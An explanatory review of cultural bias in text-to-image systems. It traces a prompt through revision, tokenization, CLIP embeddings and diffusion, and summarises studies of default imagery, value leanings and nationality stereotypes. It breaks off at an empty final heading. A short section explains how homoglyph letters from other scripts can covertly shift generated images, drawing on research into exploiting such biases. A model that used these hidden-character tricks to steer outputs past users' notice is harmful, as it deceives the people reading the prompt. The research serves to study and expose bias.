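# Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Generators and How Prompts and Pictures Can Trigger Stereotypes

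## How a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image system turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL-E and ChatGPT Images, Google's Imagen, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week from the company's own products alone. Cultural bias in these systems is a systematic lean in how they draw people, places and customs. They tend to draw Western, often American, scenes when a prompt names no culture, and often fall back on a few stock images when it names one. The language of the prompt, a hidden step that rewrites the prompt, an uploaded picture or a single letter from another alphabet can also change the result.

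These effects arise at different points in the system, which are easiest to find by following one prompt through it. The prompt "a photo of a wedding" names no country, religion or decade, but the finished picture will suggest all three, so the system has to supply them.

### Revision and tokens

In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, a step called prompt revision. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Image generation* gives the example of a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a warm, heartwarming style. Revision could add a veil or a rose garden to a wedding prompt in the same way.

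Microsoft revises every DALL-E 3 prompt sent through its Azure cloud service, and customers cannot turn this off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found that revision adds cultural stereotypes of its own. They also note that programmers can retrieve the revised text, but people using the ordinary web pages cannot see it. Some downloadable image models have no built-in revision. By contrast, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before generating the picture. Safety filters in the same product check the request and then the finished picture.

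Next, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units a model handles as single items. A token is often a word or part of one. For example, "cube" can become "cu" and "be", as Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. They estimate that the tokenizer of T5, a Google language model common in image systems, splits about 32% of the words in a large set of English captions. Every token has an entry in a fixed list, and all later steps use those entries rather than the shapes of the letters.

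### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A text encoder, which is a neural network, converts the tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text or images inside a model. Many systems use one embedding per token and also a "pooled" embedding that compresses the whole prompt into a single list, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes for Stable Diffusion 3.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

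cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). As an example with invented figures, suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and the embedding of "a photo of a wedding" was (3, 4, 0).

| Picture | Embedding | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bride in a white gown | (4, 3, 0) | (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Couple in red and gold under a canopy | (3, 0, 4) | (9 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.36 |
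| Tractor | (−4, 3, 0) | (−12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0 |

Doubling every number in a list would not change how close it is to the others, because closeness depends only on direction. Two of the pictures show weddings, but one is much closer to the phrase than the other. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning.

### How CLIP learns from captions

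The encoder behind much of this research is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It has one network for text and one for images, trained to give matching captions and pictures similar embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million captioned images from the internet. They searched for captions containing any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. The core of the query list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. A custom that English speakers seldom write about was therefore less likely to have its own query.

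Training uses batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each batch has about a billion possible pairings of a caption with an image, and only 32,768 are correct. Training adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the correct pairings and lower that of all the others, without anyone labeling the pictures or defining concepts such as a wedding.

Training therefore associates words with particular looks. If most web photos with "wedding" in the caption show a white gown, training moves the embedding of "wedding" close to white gowns because that makes the matching easier. People also leave out of captions what they take for granted. A couple in Ohio will post "our wedding", hardly ever "our American wedding", so training associates the word "wedding" on its own with American pictures.

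In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined a public set of 400 million captioned web images that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP. Their software labelled the apparent gender and the apparent race or ethnicity of nearly 200 million people. It marked more than half as unclear and about 28% as White, roughly four times the next largest racial or ethnic group. People labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the data would predict. These labels are rough, because two human annotators agreed with each other on race only a little better than the software agreed with them.

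The same team then compared the data with the models. For each of many social roles, such as "sailor", they counted how often the word appeared with images of women or of men, and measured the gender bias of CLIP and two early Stable Diffusion versions. A straight-line fit from the counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in the models. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with images of non-white people. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the mechanism applies to gender. It plausibly applies to culture too, but the study did not measure that.

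### From embeddings to a picture

Most image models of recent years are diffusion models. In the design behind Stable Diffusion, from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the model works on a compressed code of the picture instead of its pixels. As *A-STAR* (2023) describes, the model encodes the prompt as embeddings, starts with a code of pure random noise, removes some of the noise many times over, and decodes the result into an image. In every round, a calculation called cross-attention sets how strongly each piece of the text influences each region of the picture. If the embedding of "wedding" is skewed toward white gowns, it can influence the clothing from the first rounds. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Researchers who compare two prompts therefore use the same starting noise for both where the system lets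 them, and otherwise need many pictures of each.

Image models seem to need little of what the encoder provides. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with an average across unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position, which erased whatever the rest of the prompt had contributed. An AI judge still rated the pictures from three recent models about as highly as the normal ones. The test prompts were in English and covered things like counting, colour and layout, so the result is not direct evidence about culture. But it suggests that the associations a word carries by itself, whatever the sentence around it, can strongly influence the picture.

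### What has changed since 2022

Much of the best-known evidence comes from two 2022 systems, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which both use CLIP to process the prompt. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) studied both in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*. Later systems have added larger encoders or replaced CLIP with a language model. Some have moved image generation inside a multimodal model, which handles text and images together. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator of this last kind and contrasts it with DALL-E. The newer generator is autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. The most fully documented recent system is Qwen-Image-2.0, described in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba.

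| System | What encodes the prompt | How the picture forms | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | CLIP | A "prior" turns the text embedding into an image embedding; a decoder draws from that | Struppek and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | Diffusion | Struppek and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Diffusion | Spingarn and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 | T5 and a pooled CLIP embedding | Diffusion | Spingarn and colleagues |
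| FLUX.2 Klein | Qwen3, a language model | Diffusion | Spingarn and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images | Diffusion | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| GPT-4o image generation | The multimodal model itself | Autoregressive | OpenAI |

*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists text encoders ranging from a CLIP model with 354 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a T5 encoder with 4.7 billion and language models with 7 to 9 billion. The original CLIP had a limit of 76 tokens per text, while Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts prompts of about a thousand tokens. T5 was trained on text alone, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) notes, so any link it has between "wedding" and a white gown comes from what people write, not from captioned photographs.

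A cultural effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 may therefore be weaker, stronger or absent in a current system, and only a new test can show which. The Qwen team still used CLIP, though, to filter out image–caption pairs with low similarity from its training data. If CLIP gives a correctly captioned picture of an unfamiliar ceremony a low score, this kind of filter would keep the picture out of the newer model's training data.

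### Unicode, scripts and look-alike letters

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard for this, gives every character its own code, which programmers write as "U+" followed by digits in base 16. Struppek and colleagues stress that the standard encodes scripts, meaning writing systems such as Latin, Greek, Arabic or Korean Hangul, and not languages. English and Turkish share the Latin script, and Russian and Bulgarian share Cyrillic. But where two scripts have a letter of the same shape, each has its own code for it:

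| Capital | Script | Code | Small letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Latin | U+0041 | a |
| Α | Greek | U+0391 | α |
| А | Cyrillic | U+0410 | а |

Characters like these, which look the same or nearly the same but have different codes, are called homoglyphs. Fraudsters use them to register web addresses that pass for legitimate ones. If someone puts the Greek capital at the start of "A photo of a wedding", the prompt looks the same on the screen, but the tokenizer receives a different code and produces different tokens, sometimes several for one unusual character. CLIP converts text to lower case, but this does not remove the difference, because the three capitals have three separate small letters.

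Research on homoglyphs also includes looser cases. Struppek and colleagues count Å (U+00C5) as a Scandinavian, non-Latin character, but Unicode classes it as Latin, and an attentive reader can tell it from a plain A by the ring.

### Default, stereotype and accurate depiction

A default is what the system draws when the prompt leaves something open. If "a photo of a wedding" produces a white gown and a church nine times out of ten, those are the defaults. Some default is unavoidable, because a photograph has to show some place and some people. The defaults are biased when they come from the same culture every time. Urman and colleagues describe this using the linguistic idea of markedness, in which one category is assumed unless another is named. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in their web data. The topics most typical of White people included aging, pregnancy and flowers,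 which belong to no particular culture, while those for South Asian people included cricket, Bollywood and Indian religions.

A stereotype is a fixed, simplified image of a group that the system applies to its members regardless of context. A red sari may be accurate on a bride in India, but it becomes a stereotype when the system puts it on every woman in an Indian courtroom, laboratory and bus queue. Urman and colleagues distinguish stereotyping from cultural flattening, which reduces a culture to a narrow set of features repeated across unrelated subjects. On their account, stereotyping always involves flattening, but a flattened picture of a culture need not match any familiar stereotype. One image can rarely prove either, so the evidence has to come from many images of many subjects.

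Urman and colleagues say that a system should produce different outputs for different cultural contexts. A system that drew the same white-gown wedding for Ohio, Lagos and Jaipur would avoid local stereotypes but still be inaccurate. Accuracy is the hardest of these to measure because it needs a standard, which requires someone who knows what weddings in Lagos look like and how much they vary.

### Countries and languages as stand-ins for culture

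Most studies measure a proxy for culture that is easier to count than culture itself. Of the 90 papers on language models reviewed in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), 37 used region as the proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both. In *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of language technology, 72.8% of papers relied mainly on language and 22.2% on geography. Work on image generation relies more on place. *Back to the Communities* (2025) found that demographic proxies such as nationality were the most common, ahead of objects such as food and clothing and practices such as festivals. Few studies combined these types.

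Treating a language as a proxy for its dominant culture makes large comparisons possible, but it leaves some people's views out. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which uses this shortcut, acknowledges that French tends to stand for France and not for Senegal, and that Egyptians may give their opinions online in English. Coverage is also uneven. Among the papers in *CultureMINE* that compared at most ten languages, over half included English, and all but 9 of the 113 languages appeared fewer than 20 times.

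Urman and colleagues separate language from country by pairing 15 languages with 31 national or regional contexts, so that Spanish appears once with Spain and once with Mexico. This method cannot show variety within a country. A score for "India" covers both a Sikh wedding in Punjab and a Catholic one in Goa, and a system could score well without ever drawing either.

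## What the systems draw when no culture is named

Studies suggest that when a prompt such as "a house" names no country, the pictures systems draw are more American than broadly Western. Researchers have asked people around the world whether the house in the picture looks like those near them, and have compared the faces drawn for "a person" with those drawn for named nationalities. More recently, they have examined how the people in a picture treat each other. The evidence is clearer for objects and faces than for values.

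### Houses, weddings and faces

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed 540 people in 27 countries. They used DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of ten common nouns, including house, road, kitchen and wedding, from prompts such as "high definition image of a house". Each participant rated 80 pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched his or her own surroundings. Half the prompts named the participant's country and half named none. They used trick questions, such as a picture of mangoes presented as apples, to filter out careless answers.

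When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39. Americans gave the highest ratings (3.35), then Indians (3.24) and Canadians (2.82), while Greeks, Japanese and Finns gave the lowest, about 2. Raters in the United States and Canada gave DALL-E 2's houses an average of 3.95, compared with 2.09 from raters everywhere else. Naming the country raised the overall average to 3.49.

"Western" describes this pattern poorly. Germans (2.26) and the French (2.34) gave lower ratings than Brazilians (2.69) and South Africans (2.74), and Basu and colleagues found no significant difference between rich Western countries and the rest. Ratings rose with population (correlation 0.64) but not with GDP per head (−0.03). But the sample left out much of the world. The researchers tried to recruit in 88 countries and got at most two responses each from Nigeria, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh,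 and none from Egypt, Ethiopia or Vietnam. A wider sample might have shown a gap between rich and poor countries.

The best-known study of faces is Ghosh and Caliskan's *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023). They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 images for each of 136 prompts. The base prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and the others added a gender, a continent or one of 27 countries. To compare two prompts, they averaged the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of all 2,500 possible pairs of images, one from each prompt.

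Pictures of "a person" were closest to those of a person from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and furthest from those of a person from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). Among continents, Europe scored 0.71 and North America 0.68, while the paper gives Africa's score as 0.43 in one place and 0.41 in another. Pictures of "a person" were also closer to those of "a man" (0.64) than "a woman" (0.59). Regions had defaults too. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" looked much more like those of an Australian (0.77) than a Papua New Guinean (0.31).

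CLIP has biases too, which could partly account for these scores. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP embeddings, but CLIP's biases could still distort the scores. Their manual check is more convincing, because when they compared pictures by eye, their judgments agreed closely with the scores. Such checks matter because CLIP can fail badly at related tasks. When Basu and colleagues used it to pick which of two pictures better represented a country, it agreed with residents 52.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

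The numbers in these two studies are out of date because newer systems have replaced all the models they tested, but later work has found similar defaults. *Exposing Blindspots*, which also covers picture editing, reports a US-like default, and Urman and colleagues found the United States to be the least marked context in their tests of prompt revision.

### Measuring values instead of objects

A picture can also convey values through who speaks, who listens and who is having fun. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) introduced VisionValueBench, which tests whether systems lean toward particular values when the prompt doesn't specify any. It uses six dimensions that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare societies, such as power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal authority.

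The team started from 2,953 questions that other researchers had written to test the values of language models, each with two opposing answers. A language model extracted the issue behind each question and turned it into a scene meant to favour neither answer. The team then removed 180 scenes whose wording favoured one answer. One showed a manager rewarding an individual or a team "for excellent work performance", which already puts achievement first. The team drew a random sample of 960 from the remaining 2,773 scenes, or 160 per dimension.

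The tests covered six systems: Google's Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, and three with downloadable models (HiDream-O1, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4). The three downloadable models ran with their own prompt-revision tools switched on. All six systems received every scene in English and in Chinese, in three versions: one that named no country, one that added "Set the scene in the United States", and one that added the same sentence for China.

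One scene is "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". A system could draw a teacher leading the class while students raise their hands, or a teacher leaning toward a student and listening closely. To label the picture, three AI models that can read images each list visible evidence of high or low power distance. The team pools the lists, and each model checks whether every item is in the picture and whether it supports that value in this situation. Friendliness alone does not count as low power distance, and following instructions does not count as high. A teacher attending to a student's opinion counts as low, even if the teacher stays in charge. A label needs the support of two of the three models.

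The models judge the two sides separately, so a picture can support the high side only (A), the low side only (B), both or neither. The score for a dimension is

S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

Suppose a system draws 120 scenes about power distance. Ten support only high power distance, 74 only low, 16 both and 20 neither. The score leaves out the 20 that support neither, so it is (10 − 74) / (10 + 74 + 16) = −0.64. A score of −1 would mean that every remaining picture supported only low power distance. The score depends on how many pictures support each side, but not on how strongly they do.

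### How far to trust the judging

Nine people reviewed 60 of the pictures, with three reviewers per picture, and the majority agreed with the automatic labels 84.2% of the time. In about two thirds of those agreements, both the people and the models found no support for a value, which is the easier judgment. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.65. The reviewers agreed with one another about as well (0.62 on a similar measure), so the models could hardly have done much better.

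The models' errors were mostly omissions. Reviewers confirmed 187 of the 202 labels the models assigned but found 286 correct labels in all, so the models missed about a third. The reviewers could add their own evidence but worked mainly from what the models had proposed, so the check provides little information about what both missed.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a still picture can show these values. They added a detail to some prompts to convey a particular value, then asked the models to identify that value in the resulting pictures. The models were given the original scene description but not the added detail. They identified the intended value in 74–90% of pictures for four of the dimensions, but in only 64% for indulgence and 56% for uncertainty avoidance. In pictures of the same scenes made without the added detail, they identified those values 17–51% of the time.

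### The shared leaning

The table gives the range of scores across the six systems, pooled over both languages and all three country settings. It also lists survey-based country scores, which run from 0 to 100.

| Dimension and its high end | Six systems | United States | China | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance: accepting unequal authority | −0.79 to −0.60 | 40 | 80 | 64 |
| Individualism: personal choice over duty to the group | −0.02 to 0.34 | 60 | 43 | 19 |
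| Achievement: success over care and quality of life | −0.21 to −0.06 | 62 | 66 | 34 |
| Uncertainty avoidance: a need for certainty | −0.07 to 0.28 | 46 | 30 | 64 |
| Long-term orientation: patience over quick returns and tradition | 0.60 to 0.72 | 50 | 77 | 67 |
| Indulgence: free enjoyment over restraint | 0.53 to 0.80 | 68 | 24 | 45 |

The six systems come from different companies, but they share a strong leaning toward equality, enjoyment and the long term. When prompted for a family setting the rules for its home, all six drew parents and children working them out together. Most of the systems also lean toward individualism, though much less strongly, and MAI-Image-2.6-Flash does not.

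Naming a country changes the strength of these leanings more than their direction. In English prompts, setting the scene in China instead of the United States raised the power distance score by 0.31 on average and lowered individualism by 0.22. Both changes match the difference between the two countries' survey scores. In one pair of pictures from Nano Banana 2, the American version shows a guest and a higher-status host talking face to face, while in the Chinese version the guest bows slightly and offers a gift with both hands. Most scores still stayed on the same side of zero. For power distance this was the low side, although China's own score of 80 is high. Changing the prompt's language from English to Chinese had less effect, moving no dimension by more than 0.09 on average.

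### Is the leaning Western?

The systems' default profile is only partly Western. Their leanings toward equality, individualism and indulgence fit the American scores and clash with the Chinese ones. But the systems also lean toward care, while Americans score on the achievement side. On long-term orientation, the systems lean strongly toward the Chinese end, and the United States sits exactly in the middle. Five of the six systems lean toward high uncertainty avoidance, although the American score is slightly below the midpoint. Going by direction alone, the systems match Thailand and the United States on three dimensions each.

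That comparison is crude, because a score of zero for pictures does not correspond to 50 on a survey. The uncertainty avoidance result also depends on how the pictures are judged. Lyu and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute, in which the models list the possible evidence from the written scene before seeing any picture. Under that method, five of the six systems leaned the other way.

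Hofstede built his original dimensions from surveys of IBM employees, and critics have long objected that one company's staff cannot represent a nation. Values are also hard to read from pictures, because the same gesture can mean different things in different places. In addition, one side of a dimension can be easier to draw than the other. A family laughing over dinner is easier to show than a family holding back out of duty, so some of the leaning toward indulgence may come from what pictures show well.

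Another test, which does not rely on matching profiles, is to add a country to the prompt. If a scene with no named country is already American, adding "Set the scene in the United States" should change little. In English, that sentence changed the scores by a median of 0.05, while the sentence for China changed them by 0.14. The gap was narrower with Chinese prompts, at 0.06 for the United States and 0.09 for China. Scenes with no named country are therefore closer to how the systems depict the United States than to how they depict China. Because the comparison covers only these two countries, it cannot distinguish an American default from a French or Australian one.

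### How narrow the default is

A second study from November, *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), examines how many ways a system pictures a value, without considering nations. It used 70 values, most of them from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each had a positive prompt, such as "a successful person", and a negative one, such as "an unsuccessful person". Four models (Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) generated 50 images for each prompt, 28,000 in all. Software described the images and sorted them into 121 recurring types of scene, which belonged to 56 broader situations.

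In 62.8% of the pictures for success, a man in a suit sits at an office desk. Pictures for pleasure mostly showed women in swimwear on a beach, in a silk robe with wine or holding a cocktail. To measure this narrowness, the team calculated an effective number of situations for each value by squaring each situation's share of the pictures, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Fifty pictures split evenly between two situations give 2, while a split of 45 and 5 gives 1.2. The models averaged about 3.5, compared with 15.2 in an earlier cross-cultural survey where people listed situations in which these values matter. Respondents associated success with sports training and exams as well as careers.

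For the positive values, 89.0% of pictures show one person alone. Even for benevolence, which includes values such as helpfulness, the share is 62.8%. The prompt's request for "a person" explains only a small part of this. When the researchers tried "an image representing success" and similar wordings instead, the share of solitary figures fell from 90.4% to 78.4%. They call the result an individualistic worldview, but they compared no countries, so they cannot show that the solitary figure is specifically Western. The systems in VisionValueBench leaned only weakly toward individualism, but many of its scenes require several people, and being alone differs from putting one's own wishes before the group's.

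The models can draw a wider range of scenes for these values than they do by default. When the researchers added scenes that had been missing, such as "a group of people of different ages celebrating at home" for success, the effective number of scene types for FLUX.2 rose from 3.3 to 18.7. Some of that rise was inevitable, because they added 20 different scenes for each value, but it still shows that the models are able to draw the missing scenes.

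### Where the default comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes, supported by different kinds of evidence. They have measured the data to study the origin of the training images and the role of filtering. They have also run experiments that varied prompt revision and tuning to people's tastes, and observed what happened to the pictures.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied English captions from three large image collections that developers use for training. They selected captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as kitchens, cars and wedding dresses, and used a language model to identify the country from any place names. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions with a location, all of Africa for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its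 economy (0.82) but only weakly with its income per head (0.22, reported for one collection). That weak correlation may help explain why the 2023 ratings did not follow income per head.

The geographic mix of the pictures depends heavily on the language of their captions. South America accounted for 26.4% of those with Spanish captions, and Japan was the most common country among those with Japanese captions. A developer who trains mainly on English captions is therefore also choosing where most of the pictures come from.

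More than half of the English captions named no place, rising to over 80% for kitchens and living rooms. These captions probably matter most for the default because they most resemble a prompt with no country, but the method cannot link them to one. If Americans are especially likely to leave out their country, as in "our wedding", the true American share is higher than the study's estimate. A full test would train the same model on two collections that differ only in origin, which Basu and colleagues did not attempt. The closest evidence comes from Girrbach and colleagues, who found that counts in the training data predict much of a model's gender bias.

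Developers discard much of the image data they collect. For some versions of Stable Diffusion, they selected training images with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive a picture is. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports an audit of this predictor on about 330,000 artworks. It gave the highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. The predictor also disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and removed more of those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The audit shows that the filter changes the training data, but not how much this affects the generated pictures.

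**Tuning to raters' tastes.** Many developers use reward models, which score generated pictures and often learn from people's choices between them. A developer can train an image model to earn higher scores, or generate several pictures and keep the one that scores highest. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when the score goes up. For a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they found starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, without changing the prompt or the image model. If the score measured only quality, the picture would improve and the doctor would still be an Asian woman.

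Raising an image's score from the reward model ImageReward turned 76.1% of non-White subjects White, and raising its score from another reward model, HPS, turned 89.2% White. Subjects who started out White nearly always stayed White. Lowering the scores left most non-White subjects non-White. A separate test on sets of similar portraits may explain this, since both reward models gave White faces the highest scores, even for prompts such as "dishonest".

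This is the most direct evidence for any of the causes, but the experiment used small models that draw a picture in one step. It also changed the noise, whereas developers more often use reward models to retrain the image model. CLIP-based software judged each person's apparent race, which is not the same as culture.

Lyu and colleagues ran HiDream-O1 with and without its prompt-revision tool. With revision, individualism rose by 0.13 and uncertainty avoidance rose from −0.36 to +0.18. One scene described a person who had chosen between a family celebration and a personal plan. The tool rewrote it as a joyful figure on a mountain summit and left out the family. In FLUX.2, revision lowered uncertainty avoidance, so the effect depends on the tool.

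### Can a system be culturally neutral?

*The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models* (Cetinic, 2022) argues that no correction can produce a system without a culture, because every correction also comes from a culture. The paper compares DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion, whose base model was trained on largely unfiltered web images. OpenAI had removed violent and sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data, tried to correct the resulting imbalances, and deleted duplicates. Deleting duplicates stops a model from copying pictures, but it also weakens associations that people in a culture share. The prompt "Starry night" produced something close to Van Gogh's painting in Stable Diffusion and a more literal image in DALL-E 2.

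For another prompt, "Songs of faith and devotion", Stable Diffusion drew mostly Christian imagery and DALL-E 2 mostly Eastern imagery. Cetinic suspects the Eastern imagery came from an attempt to remove a Western bias, which would mean the correction replaced one bias with another. Decisions about which images were unacceptable and which imbalances to fix reflected the ethics of a particular time and place, mostly Silicon Valley.

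The examples come from a handful of prompts to two old models, and the explanation for the Eastern imagery is a guess, since OpenAI did not publish its training data. But the argument does not depend on either. A developer who wants a fair default for "a house" could defend several rules, but each would favour some people over others. Matching the world's population would make about a third of the houses Indian or Chinese. Giving every country an equal share would produce as many houses from Tuvalu as from India. Matching the user's location would show an Indian student in Ohio mostly American houses.

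Some defaults can still be better than others. Cetinic considers a culturally agnostic model impossible and a culturally inclusive one very difficult but possible, and suggests using models to study the cultures they learned from. The default is therefore a decision developers make, and they can disclose it and let users change it. Lyu and colleagues also want systems to show users the values in their pictures and to respond more fully when a prompt names a country.

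Researchers face the same choice, because measuring bias requires a definition of unbiased. In their study of captions, Basu and colleagues used real-world statistics, such as how many cars or hotels each country has. They counted a country as underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two thirds of its real share. Averaged over eight kinds of things, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often were, while the United States was consistently overrepresented.

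## What the systems draw when a culture is named

Adding a country to a prompt usually helps, as the higher ratings in the survey by Basu and colleagues showed. But the country's name often changes more than the location shown. A prompt for an Ethiopian man and his car can produce a battered car, and a prompt for a middle-class Indian family can produce an image in which every woman wears a sari. Some such details make a country recognisable, others are stereotypes, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

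### How one word affects the whole picture

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for photos of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. The prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce scenes of war.

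Objects changed in the same way. The team generated 100 pictures each of household objects, first with no location in the prompt and then with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added. Measured by CLIP embeddings, 96% of the kitchens and 99% of the front doors generated without a location were closest to the North American versions. The African versions differed most from these defaults, and many showed signs of poverty.

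The prompt does not specify the car's condition, and training captions probably influence how the model fills it in. People seldom name their own country in a caption, so English captions containing "Ethiopian" are more likely to come from journalists, charities and travellers, who photograph what strikes an outsider. This would explain why naming a nationality changes the car as well as the man, but Bianchi and colleagues did not test it.

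Researchers tested whether users could avoid the stereotype by rewording the prompt. "A photo of an African man and his fancy house" still produced a hut or a damaged building, as did a prompt with the word "mansion". Asking for "a wealthy African man" produced a man in a suit, but the house was still a hut or a damaged building. Google's image search found an African man in opulent African-style clothes in front of an ornate house, so suitable photographs existed online.

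OpenAI's safeguards for DALL-E worked for some prompts, such as those about occupations, where the people pictured had a range of skin tones. But DALL-E still drew simpler, more worn houses next to an African man than next to an American man. When the prompt placed both men beside one house, DALL-E drew the house in good condition.

Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples to draw attention to the problem. The examples show that reworded prompts could fail in two systems from 2022, but the researchers did not count how often they did.

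### Checking pictures against a list of stereotypes

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) measured how often stereotypes appeared in pictures of 135 nationalities. It started from SeeGULL, a collection of nearly 7,000 stereotypes that each pair a group with an attribute, such as Mexicans with "sombrero" or Germans with "practical".

Only some of these attributes are visible. A viewer can check a picture for a sombrero, but intelligence has no fixed appearance. Three raters therefore judged whether a picture could show each of the collection's 1,994 attributes, and the team kept the 385 that all three agreed it could. Most of the clearest cases were objects, colours and physical features. The list also includes words such as "poor" and "fashionable", which viewers have to infer from clothes or surroundings.

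Stable Diffusion 1.4 then drew 15 pictures of a person of each nationality. Without being told the nationality, new raters saw the pictures next to a set of attributes, half of them visual stereotypes of that nationality and half random visual attributes. The raters selected every attribute they could see. The likelihood of an attribute is the number of times raters selected it divided by the number of times it was shown. Jha and colleagues define the stereotypical tendency as the average likelihood of the stereotypes divided by the average likelihood of the random attributes.

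Across the nationalities, stereotypes were about three times as likely to appear as random attributes. Individual results varied widely:

| Group | Likelihood of a stereotype | Likelihood of a random attribute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudanese | 0.38 | 0.01 | 27.4 |
| Nigerians | 0.08 | 0.00 | 27.3 |
| Indians | 0.15 | 0.01 | 12.1 |
| Mexicans | 0.20 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Americans | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
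| French | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.9 |

The ratio can mislead. It is almost the same for Sudanese and Nigerians, but raters saw Sudanese stereotypes nearly five times as often as Nigerian ones. The Nigerian ratio is high only because the random attributes hardly ever appeared. Also, not every attribute on the list is undesirable in a picture, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge. "Brown" is on the list for Indians, and many Indians have brown skin.

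A second experiment supports Bianchi's examples with data on 135 nationalities. The team added stereotypical and non-stereotypical attributes to the prompts for each nationality and compared the pictures using CLIP. For 121 nationalities, the pictures made without any attribute were closer to the stereotypical set than to the non-stereotypical set. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like those of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while rich and poor Swiss people were easy to tell apart. Across all attributes tested, the average cosine similarity between the stereotypical and non-stereotypical sets was 0.91 for Bangladeshis and 0.83 for the Swiss. Scores were generally higher for groups from the Global South (mostly poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America), though some of that gap could come from CLIP's own biases.

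The team also tried captioning software in place of the raters. Its captions mentioned cows and elephants for Indians even though the pictures did not necessarily contain any. The human raters identified with various nationalities but all lived in the United States. They could choose only from the attributes offered, so they could not report that a Bangladeshi scene contained Indian details.

### What people from the depicted communities noticed

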